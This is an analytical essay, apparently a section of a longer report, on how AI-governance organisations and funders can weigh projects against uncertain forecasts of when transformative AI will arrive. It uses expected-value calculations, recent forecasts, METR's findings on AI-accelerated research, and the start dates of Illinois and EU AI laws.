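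The decade he was writing about is now over, and the threat is closer. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait now that people can examine the systems that worry them, and growth has fewer years to compound. His framework therefore favours more direct work, such as writing rules and testing models, than it did in 2014.

One reader objected at the time that Ord undervalued early direct work. The reader argued that people learn things from concrete research that they wouldn't learn from abstract planning, and that interesting research attracts colleagues who want to do more of it. Ord had partly allowed for this, but he valued early research mainly for helping to set the course and build the field. The history of AI governance fits both views, because people needed to do some early work on actual policies to find out how uncertain their goals were.

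### Work that takes years to pay off

The time between starting a piece of work and its having an effect is its payoff delay. If the work counts only when it takes effect before transformative AI arrives, its expected value is:

*V* × *P*(*T* > *d*)

*V* is the value of the work if it takes effect in time, *d* is the payoff delay, and *T* is the time until transformative AI arrives.

Ord has used this reasoning to decide whether to write another book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, because the author has to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, and wait for it to be published and read. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if the date didn't matter. Ord used to think there was no time for another book, but he now believes he gave that argument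 too much weight.

The same rule can compare two projects. Suppose a briefing for a parliamentary committee would take effect after one year and be worth 1 unit. A university course for future AI inspectors would take effect after six years and be worth 3. Both need the same amount of labour. Their expected values depend on the forecast:

| | Early forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives within 1 year | 15% | 5% |
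| Chance that AI arrives within 6 years | 75% | 30% |
| Expected value of the briefing | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Expected value of the course | 0.75 | 2.10 |
| Break-even ratio | 3.4 | 1.36 |

The break-even ratio is how many times more valuable the slow project must be to match the quick one. If *q* marks the quick project and *s* the slow one, they are equally good when:

*V*ₛ / *V*q = *P*(*T* > *d*q) / *P*(*T* > *d*ₛ)

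With the early forecast, this ratio is 0.85 / 0.25, or 3.4, so a course worth 3 falls slightly short. With the broad forecast, it is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, which the course easily exceeds.

Someone who can't choose between the two forecasts could give each a weight of one half. The briefing is then worth 0.90 and the course about 1.43. The course is worth more overall because its advantage over the briefing under the broad forecast is much larger than its disadvantage under the early one.

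The comparison changes if the slow project also takes more labour. Suppose the course needs six years of full-time work, and the same person could instead write a new briefing every year. If the chance of arrival rises by five percentage points a year, as the broad forecast allows, the six briefings are worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70, or 4.95. The course would have to be worth about seven times as much as one briefing to match them. To justify a slow project, the chance of early arrival must be low and the payoff must be large for the labour used. Projects that train people or found organisations often have such a payoff.

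### Ord's case for broad timelines

In March 2026 Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In his July interview with Wiblin, he repeated the median and said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

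He gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all who disagree are wrong. Many of these people are also very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 at the time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. He gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next and 13% to the one after that, so a campaigner who planned only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the probability.

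Disagreement among experts doesn't always justify a wide range of dates. If one group has better evidence, the others' forecasts should count for less. Ord replies that the experts come from different fields, and that nobody is in a good position to judge all of their evidence.

Ord thinks governments and the wider public do too little to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI, when they would be least ready, so he wants them to give it more weight than its probability alone would suggest. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have the opposite problem, and rely so heavily on early arrival that they neglect work that needs five years or more.

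Planning for later arrival also means planning for a different world. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one more president, other companies may lead the field, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. The date can also change whether a policy helps or harms. US export controls on chips may hold China back if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but by 2035 they may have given China thirteen years and a strong reason to build a better chip industry of its own. Much of the uncertainty about whether governance goals are good or bad may therefore come from uncertainty about timelines.

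Ord argues for slow work with two examples from his own life. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told Ord that he was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but they are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed, because people forget the organisations that closed. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines.

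### The forecasts in late 2026

Ord gave these forecasts before some of the year's most important evidence came out on 5 November, when METR published an eleven-week investigation into how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though people still controlled the research and mainly used the models as assistants.

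Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark index is Anthropic's own version of a public one, and the investigation covered a single company. Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gathered those estimates from informal polls and interviews. The measured rise in benchmark scores, which is better evidence, is much smaller.

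The AI Futures Project, which produced the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, responded within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures implied AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

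These forecasts have changed quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three ways of predicting the automated coder gave almost the same date, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence, but they agreed partly because he had guessed the inputs for all of them. Even his forecasting model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred in November. Some of the simpler calculations in the November update are also not fully independent of each other, because they all extend trends from roughly the same year of data.

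Others who take METR's findings seriously have reached different conclusions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted material. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people who should have changed their forecasts months earlier are now overreacting.

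Two large forecasting projects give later dates, but both collected their forecasts before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In July, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, listed two AI questions with very different dates.

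| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would rather use alone than the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
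| Ord | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 | March and July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

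These dates come from forecasts that differ in what they predict and what they assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of reaching their threshold before 2100 at 80%, so a median of 2050, conditional on reaching it before 2100, implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments agreed to a pause next spring and no superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, that would be a major success for governance and would not make the forecast wrong.

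The gap between Ord and the AI Futures Project also partly concerns what happens after AI becomes very intelligent. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compared a superintelligent system fresh from training to a brilliant graduate applying for a first job. The system might, for example, need experience of a particular company before it could do senior work there. He guessed that this could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. On this view, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while the wider economy changed much later.

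The deadline for governance work depends on what the work is meant to do. A rule about how companies may use AI to build more powerful AI has to take effect before they automate their research. A law to protect workers from mass unemployment can come later, when AI starts to replace them in large numbers. The same forecasts can therefore imply very different deadlines for the two.

METR's report should make early arrival look more likely, even to people who doubt the most dramatic forecasts. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years and another forecast's 85%. The combined chance is 52.5%, so a project that takes five years keeps a little under half its value, compared with 80% under Ord's estimate alone. A project that would have been worth three times as much as the best quick alternative might still be better.

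### What success is worth at different dates

Work that finishes before transformative AI arrives may be more valuable for some arrival dates than for others, but the payoff-delay rule treats it as equally valuable for all of them. Leverage is the expected impact of a given effort if transformative AI arrives at a particular time. People choosing which date to prepare for should multiply the leverage at each date by its probability.

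*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought, separates two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The other is to make the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

Let *s* be the probability of avoiding a takeover and *v* the value of the future if humanity avoids one. On Forethought's scale, a takeover has a value of 0 and the best achievable future has a value of 1. Then:

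- **Takeover impact** = increase in *s* × *v*
- **Trajectory impact** = *s* × increase in *v*

Suppose *s* is 80% and *v* is 0.25. A safety test that raises *s* by two percentage points is worth 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005. A constitutional reform that raises *v* by 0.01 is worth 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. If *v* were 0.5, the safety test would be worth twice as much, even though it would reduce takeover risk by the same amount. Preventing takeover and improving the future therefore each make the other more valuable.

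Forethought considers three dates by which companies might fully automate AI research. If they do so by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably be ahead, and capabilities may rise too fast for governments to respond. By 2035, AI will have been spreading through the economy for a decade and institutions will be more used to it, but China may have taken the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and progress after automation will probably be slower.

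Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated *v* for these dates by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on humanity avoiding takeover and getting past the problems in the rows above it.

| Probability of | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
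| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future (*v*)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

(Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, so the note exaggerates how much worse she thinks 2045 is.)

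Mia's reasoning in the first row shows how later arrival could both help and harm. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries, and a 22% chance that a coup there would then concentrate power. Together these produce about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China only a 10% chance of a decisive advantage, but a 50% chance that this would lead to extreme concentration of power, which adds 5 points. For arrival in 2035, she lowers the risk from the United States to 5.5 points because institutions would be better prepared, but raises the risk from China to 15.

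On Mia's figures, avoiding a takeover in 2035 is worth 1.29 times as much as avoiding one in 2027 (0.27 / 0.21). On Will's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research became fully automated in 2035. If the two dates were equally likely, she would have to reduce the risk in the 2027 scenario by 1.29 points on Mia's figures, or 1.54 on Will's, for that work to be equally valuable. If 2035 were twice as likely as 2027, she would need about 2.6 or 3.1 points.

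Forethought thinks some people can meet this requirement. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may achieve much more if AI arrives early, because few people are working on the problem and much of the risk remains. It therefore suggests that they focus on shorter timelines.

Forethought thinks funders who want to prevent takeover should plan for dates closer to 2035. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, they won't have time to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because new organisations need to hire and train people first. If it arrives around 2035, they can build up those organisations, and may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that are as capable as people but still under control. Their money can also grow in the meantime. Forethought estimates that effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that pace resources would multiply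 by between 2.6 and 9.3 over ten years.

Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future if there is no takeover focus on even later dates, such as 2045. It expects takeover to be less likely then, so their improvements would be more likely to matter. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much in 2045. But Forethought isn't sure that people could achieve the same improvement in 2045. Those who worry about AI risk have close ties to today's leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or one in China.

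The researchers put little trust in their numbers. Forethought published the work as a rough note, and Mia describes most of her estimates as "illegible guesses". They had expected later AI to mean a better future, until they thought harder about China. They say that estimating on another day, or with a slightly different model, could easily have made 2027 look best. They consider the method more important than the results.

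The figures support that caution. If Mia had used the same numbers for 2027 and 2035 in the last two rows, 2035 would be only 4% better than 2027. The same change would shrink Will's advantage for 2035 to 6%. Most of the difference therefore comes from guesses about whether powerful people will have good values and reason well about them. Mia and Will disagree greatly about this. In the row on values, Will's estimate for 2027 is less than a third of Mia's. Their agreement that 2035 is best is weak evidence, especially since they work together and considered many of the same arguments.

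### Should most people prepare for early arrival?

A reader of Ord's March essay accepted much of it but argued that most people working on AI risk should still focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives early. The reader's reasons were that work has more leverage in those scenarios, that they are quite likely, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if transformative AI comes later.

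The argument from leverage partly depends on the field being neglected. In the discussion of Ord's 2014 analysis, one reader suggested that people who start early do a larger share of all the work if AI comes soon. Another replied that doing the easiest tasks now leaves harder ones for people who come later, so there is no overall gain. But this holds only if the later people arrive in time. If transformative AI comes in 2028, people who would have joined the field in 2032 can't do those tasks, so whoever does them now adds the tasks' full value.

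The reader also thinks leverage is higher because early arrival is riskier. This reason is less convincing by itself, since a large risk may be hard to reduce. If AI in 2027 would bring a 90% chance of takeover and a new law could reduce it only to 89%, the law would achieve less than one that cut a 30% risk to 28% in 2035. However, policies are easier to design for a world that still resembles today's, and Ord agrees that this is an advantage. Overall, the case for higher leverage looks good for people who can start now but weak for large funders.

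If the probability of early arrival is *p*, focusing on early arrival is better when its leverage is more than (1 − *p*) / *p* times the leverage of later arrival. Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years, so early arrival would need more than four times the leverage. The reader gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and at 50% any advantage in leverage would be enough. The estimates differ partly because AI could automate AI research before it transforms the world. METR's later findings support the reader's higher estimate, but they don't show how quickly the wider effects would follow.

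Governance work that prepares for early transformative AI is often still useful if the AI arrives later. A law that makes companies report AI incidents would be useful in 2028 and probably also in 2035. Forethought expects people who work on early arrival to build a research community that could later turn to other problems. But Ord worries about campaigners who compromise their principles to please whoever is in power now, or who warn of catastrophe by a particular year. If that year passes without one, people may dismiss their later warnings too.

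Even work that keeps much of its value if AI arrives late can have a lower expected value than slower work. Suppose a quick campaign is worth 1 unit if AI arrives early and 0.6 if it arrives late, while a programme to train senior officials is worth nothing if AI arrives early and 3 units if it arrives late. With a 50% chance of early arrival, the campaign has an expected value of 0.8 and the programme 1.5. The campaign is the better choice only if the chance of early arrival exceeds about 71%. Forethought points out that some long-term work must begin now to be ready in time, so its value would be lost if everyone put it off.

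Deciding to prepare for early arrival also leaves open how to do it. Another of Ord's readers argued that researchers are less likely to solve alignment if they have less time, so people who take short timelines seriously should put more effort into slowing AI down. The reader also thought that people working on AI's other problems rarely explain how anyone would solve them if AI arrived soon. On this view, the field may be preparing badly for early arrival even if it often discusses it.

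Ord argued that people should specialise. In the interview with Wiblin, he granted that preparing for early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the advice that everybody should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. For example, he thought building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project if it were ten years away.

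This is compatible with most people preparing for early arrival, because each additional person usually adds less than the one before. Suppose 100 people can prepare for either early or late arrival, and quadrupling the number of people working on either only doubles what they achieve. If the first person preparing for early arrival would achieve 1.5 times as much in expectation as the first preparing for late arrival, the best division is about 69 people on early arrival and 31 on late. If all 100 asked separately which date mattered more, they would all choose early arrival and nobody would prepare for late arrival.

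Whether the next person should work on early or late arrival therefore depends on what others are already doing. Ord believes people working on AI risk already lean strongly towards early arrival, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what the whole field is working on.

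## Choosing strategies and milestones for early and late arrival

An organisation has to set next year's budget even though forecasters may never agree on when transformative AI will arrive. Some of its work could be useful regardless of the date. The rest is a bet on early or late arrival, and the milestones for judging its progress depend on the date.

### Policies that depend on the date

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, sort policies by how sensitive they are to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AI could reach that threshold well before it transforms the world. The researchers work at RAND, an American research organisation, and wrote mainly for US policymakers. Language models did most of the drafting,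 which the researchers directed, checked and revised.

| Policy | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Hiring technical experts into government | Whenever AGI arrives |
| Building the capacity to evaluate AI systems | Whenever AGI arrives |
| Tracking trends in AI capabilities | Whenever AGI arrives |
| Keeping up forums for international coordination | Whenever AGI arrives |
| Imposing aggressive safety requirements soon | If AGI arrives early |
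| Waiting to see how jobs change before helping workers | If AGI arrives late |

The policies in the top four rows build general abilities that don't depend on a particular kind of AI. If developers abandoned today's language models for something quite different, a rule written for language models might become useless, but a good team of evaluators could start studying the new systems.

Sarma and colleagues also compare the harms of preparing too early and too late. A testing laboratory that a government builds in the 2020s will still be useful if AGI arrives in 2050, but a government with no laboratory in the early 2030s could find dangerous systems already in use. They don't think this justifies every precaution, because people can defend almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Premature rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can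 discourage research without anyone knowing what it would have found.

Even policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives take time to work. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of these preparations may not mature in time if AGI arrives by 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect. They therefore propose starting immediately and giving priority to whatever a government can do quickly.

They also sort policies only by timing. They want the government to support American AI research and infrastructure continuously, whatever the forecasts, because research programmes and skilled workforces take years to build. But Muehlhauser thought, with low confidence, that similar subsidies would do more harm than good. A policy can do harm whenever AI arrives, so longtermists have to check separately whether it helps or harms.

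Different policies can also respond to different signs. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers could follow measured job losses, but governments need years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so they would have to build them before knowing how many people would use them.

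### Rules that wait for a capability

A law can take effect when AI reaches a specified capability instead of on a fixed date. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) proposes strict requirements that start automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. The paper presents this as a way to prepare for sudden breakthroughs while people still disagree about timelines.

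Suppose one legislator thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to disable a power grid by 2029, and another thinks the chance is 10%. Strict security rules would cost companies $1 billion a year. If the rules began on a fixed date in 2029, the sceptical legislator would see a 90% chance that the money would be wasted. If they began only once AI had this ability, she would put the expected cost in 2029 at $100 million, and both legislators could vote for the bill because companies would pay only when there was a real danger.

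The rule works only if someone notices that AI has reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model may do better in a slightly different setting or after further improvements. They therefore want large safety margins.

The margin also has to allow time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Better tools could add 20 points to its score after the test, so the threshold should be 40% or lower. If companies then need nine months to install the required security, and scores rise by two points a month, the threshold has to drop another 18 points, to 22%. If scores rise by four points a month, it has to drop to 4%.

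A rule of this kind requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve, though not of when it will become dangerous. Preparation makes that forecast less important. If companies had installed most of the security in advance and needed only three more months to finish, a threshold of 28% would be low enough even at the faster pace. This supports Bengio and colleagues' demand that governments now build the capacity to license and halt AI development, before they need it.

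Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that set off a planned response. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that people struggle to choose good thresholds in advance, that people then disagree about what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

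FrontierMath, one of their own indicators, illustrates the problem. In April 2026 they listed this set of very hard mathematics problems among the tasks on which leading models remained well below expert level. Suppose a government had set a trip wire at a score of 50%, and a model passed it a few months later. The government would have to respond to a result that shows great mathematical ability but provides little direct evidence about danger.

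In the history that Sarma and colleagues describe, though, governments may have ignored the earlier milestones because no law required them to respond to an examination result. Their inaction is therefore weak evidence about what would happen under a law that triggered a response automatically.

Sarma and colleagues also want concrete triggers for reassessing a strategy, which narrows their dispute with Bengio and colleagues. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would lead them to reconsider plans that assume late arrival, whereas Bengio and colleagues would have some requirements take effect without a new decision.

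A review can consider new circumstances, but it can also end with no decision, especially when a profitable model is at stake. Company promises have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues ask companies to make "if-then" commitments, which name the safety measures they will take if tests find a particular dangerous capability. Anthropic's promise to pause was close to such a commitment, but the company withdrew it.

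It makes sense to automate responses that do little damage if the alarm proves false. For example, crossing a threshold could automatically give independent testers 60 days with a model before the developer uses it more widely. Officials would still have to decide whether to ban the model. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a similar mix of automatic rules and human judgment for public bodies. Preset conditions would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, and officials would review the arrangement every three or six months. The design is plausible, but Xavier has not tested it.

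### How long new laws take to begin

Most AI laws still use fixed dates. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only some duties start then, including disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection. Large developers don't have to follow a published safety framework or undergo audits until 1 January 2028.

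The European Union postponed some duties it had already adopted. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for systems the law classes as high-risk. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

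To see how much these delays matter, we can compare an early forecast with a late one. The early forecast gives an even chance that transformative AI arrives by December 2028. The late one gives an even chance by December 2046. That is close to the median of 2047 that Sarma and colleagues cite from a large survey of AI researchers, although the survey asked about machines that outperform people at every task. If the chance of arrival is the same in every year that transformative AI has not yet arrived, the probability that a duty begins in time is:

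*P*(*T* > *d*) = 0.5^(*d*/*m*)

Here *d* is the delay and *m* is the time to the median, which is two years in the early forecast and 20 in the late one. Counting from early December 2026:

| Duty | Delay | Begins in time, early forecast | Begins in time, late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: disclosure to the state | 1 month | 97% | Over 99% |
| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | 12 months | 71% | 97% |
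| Illinois: safety frameworks and audits | 13 months | 69% | 96% |
| EU: high-risk AI in regulated products | 20 months | 56% | 94% |

The figures assume that nobody changes the dates again. Under the original timetable, the EU's duties for regulated products had a 79% chance of beginning in time on the early forecast and a 98% chance on the late one. Postponing them lowered that chance by 23 percentage points on the early forecast but only about three on the late one. The duties for stand-alone systems would already have been in force under the original timetable.

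A longtermist may still care more about the Illinois delay, because the Illinois law deals directly with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways. These include help with making biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. The postponed EU duties mostly concern ordinary uses of AI in areas such as employment and migration, and the EU's separate rules for the most capable models already apply.

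The audits could also take longer to have an effect than their start date suggests. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028 and publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. If the first reports came out in January 2029, there would be a 49% chance on the early forecast that they appeared before transformative AI. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework might pass. If a published audit found a serious breach and the developer then changed its conduct, that would be much better evidence of progress than the start date.

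Companies sometimes comply with a law before they have to. OpenAI released a safety framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and designed it to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). This suggests some of the benefit could come before 2028. But California and New York had already passed laws that require such frameworks, so OpenAI might have published one without Illinois. Illinois added a requirement for audits, and the framework doesn't show that OpenAI will arrange them early.

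### Windows that close

People who expect late arrival have a good reason to wait, because rules written in ten years could draw on much better evidence. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the chance to pass good rules may not last that long. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, requested the report.

Bommasani and colleagues use the security of the internet as their main example. The early network was built for a small community whose members trusted each other, though researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet, but it spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The courts punished Morris, but policymakers did not require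 structural changes. By 2002 the network involved commercial providers, governments and huge numbers of users, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the security flaws had become locked in.

The case shows that even a famous accident may not lead to reform, which should worry anyone who plans to wait for one. But we can't use it to estimate how often policy windows close, because Bommasani and colleagues chose it to illustrate the problem. Their cost estimates are also inconsistent. They put the annual damage to the United States at millions of dollars, but consumer losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be at least hundreds of billions.

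Early choices that last can also preserve mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues accept that acting on limited evidence may produce useless rules, and want governments to be able to revise both a threshold and the quantity it is based on. The Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed this by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so the law will cover more models without amendment. It could still miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. State officials must recommend any updates in a yearly report, but the first isn't due until January 2029.

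Suppose the window for passing a law has a 5% chance of closing each year. Waiting three years then means a 14% chance of missing it. On the late forecast, transformative AI has only a 10% chance of arriving during those three years, so the closing window is the bigger reason to act now. On the early forecast, the chance of arrival is 65%, which makes waiting a bad idea even if the window stays open.

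Passing a law with a delayed start is one way to use a policy window before it closes. Suppose a bill for immediate audits has a 20% chance of passing, and a bill that delays them by 13 months has a 60% chance. On the early forecast, the delayed bill gives a 41% chance (0.6 × 0.69) that audits begin before transformative AI, about twice the immediate bill's chance. But the EU's postponement shows that legislators can move an agreed date. If there were also a 50% chance that they postponed the audits until it was too late, the delayed bill's chance would fall to about 21%, roughly the same as the immediate bill's. Groups that win a delayed law therefore need to keep some money to defend its start date.

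### Credibility for a later "crunch time"

Some people are preparing for a period of important AI decisions that hasn't begun yet. In 2021 Muehlhauser described a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that matter most for transformative AI. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of the decisions, along with AI companies that have very large amounts of computing power.

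Few people agreed on which goals to pursue, so one of his suggestions was to build credibility through many years of dedicated service. People could keep studying the problem and use their influence once the goals were clearer. This strategy avoids some sign uncertainty because it postpones the choice of goal, but most of its benefit comes late. Somebody who joined a government in 2021 would have 14 years of experience if crunch time began in 2035, but somebody who joins now would have only two if transformative AI arrived at the end of 2028.

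People who followed the advice in 2021 now have to decide when to use their influence. Suppose an official can contest only one major AI policy decision, and her influence grows every year she waits. On the early forecast, transformative AI has a 29% chance of arriving in each year she waits, so her influence would have to grow by more than 41% a year to make waiting worthwhile. On the late forecast, the yearly chance is 3.4%, and growth of about 3.5% would be enough. An official who expects early arrival should probably speak up now, even if that means losing a promotion.

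The available career figures only partly test the strategy. GovAI and MATS both report that most of the people they trained went on to work in the field, but these figures don't show how many work in the offices that Muehlhauser expected to matter, or whether anyone there listens to them. GovAI's figure also covers fellows only a year after the programme, which is very early to judge a strategy that depends on long service.

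A better test would follow the people who entered the Technology Policy Fellowship, which Muehlhauser recommended to those considering US government careers. It would record their employers and seniority each year from 2023 to 2026, and do the same for applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the fellows held more senior jobs in relevant agencies than those applicants, that would be good evidence that the fellowship had helped them gain influential positions. To show that it had affected AI policy, somebody would still have to trace particular decisions to the fellows' advice.

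### One organisation and three dates

Suppose an organisation with 20 staff wants independent experts to test powerful AI models before companies use them widely. In December 2026 it writes a separate plan for each of three possible arrival dates.

| | Arrival around 2028 | Arrival around 2035 | Arrival around 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy** | Get existing testers into leading companies | Help governments build skilled inspectorates | Build institutions that can train their own successors |
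| **Early milestone** | June 2027: testers examine models inside three leading companies | December 2029: 40 people it trained work for government testing bodies | December 2032: five universities run courses for inspectors without its money |
| **Later milestone** | December 2027: a company delays a profitable model because of what testers found | December 2031: government inspectors have ordered a change to a powerful model | December 2038: US and Chinese inspectors regularly check each other's tests |
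| **Review** | Every three months | Every year | Every two years |
| **Drop the strategy if** | Fewer than two companies have admitted testers by September 2027 | Fewer than 20 people have such jobs by December 2030 | Fewer than two courses pay for themselves by December 2034 |
| **Switch to** | Helping governments prepare to shut down dangerous systems | Placing experienced testers in governments | Writing the tests into international standards |
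| **100 newly trained specialists in December 2027** | Little progress | Strong progress | Some progress, if they train others |

Plans with more time have longer gaps between reviews, so each plan gets eight or nine reviews before the end of its arrival year. A yearly review would be reasonable for the 2035 plan but would give the 2028 plan only two chances to correct a mistake.

In each plan, the organisation waits until the review after a missed early milestone before dropping the strategy, because a good strategy can miss a target through bad luck. Suppose it sets a target for every quarter of the 2028 plan, and a working strategy misses each target 20% of the time. If the organisation dropped strategies after any miss, it would have an 83% chance of dropping the working one within two years. If it waited for two misses in a row, the chance would be 22%. It would still have a 96% chance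 of dropping a failing strategy that missed 70% of its targets. These figures assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely.

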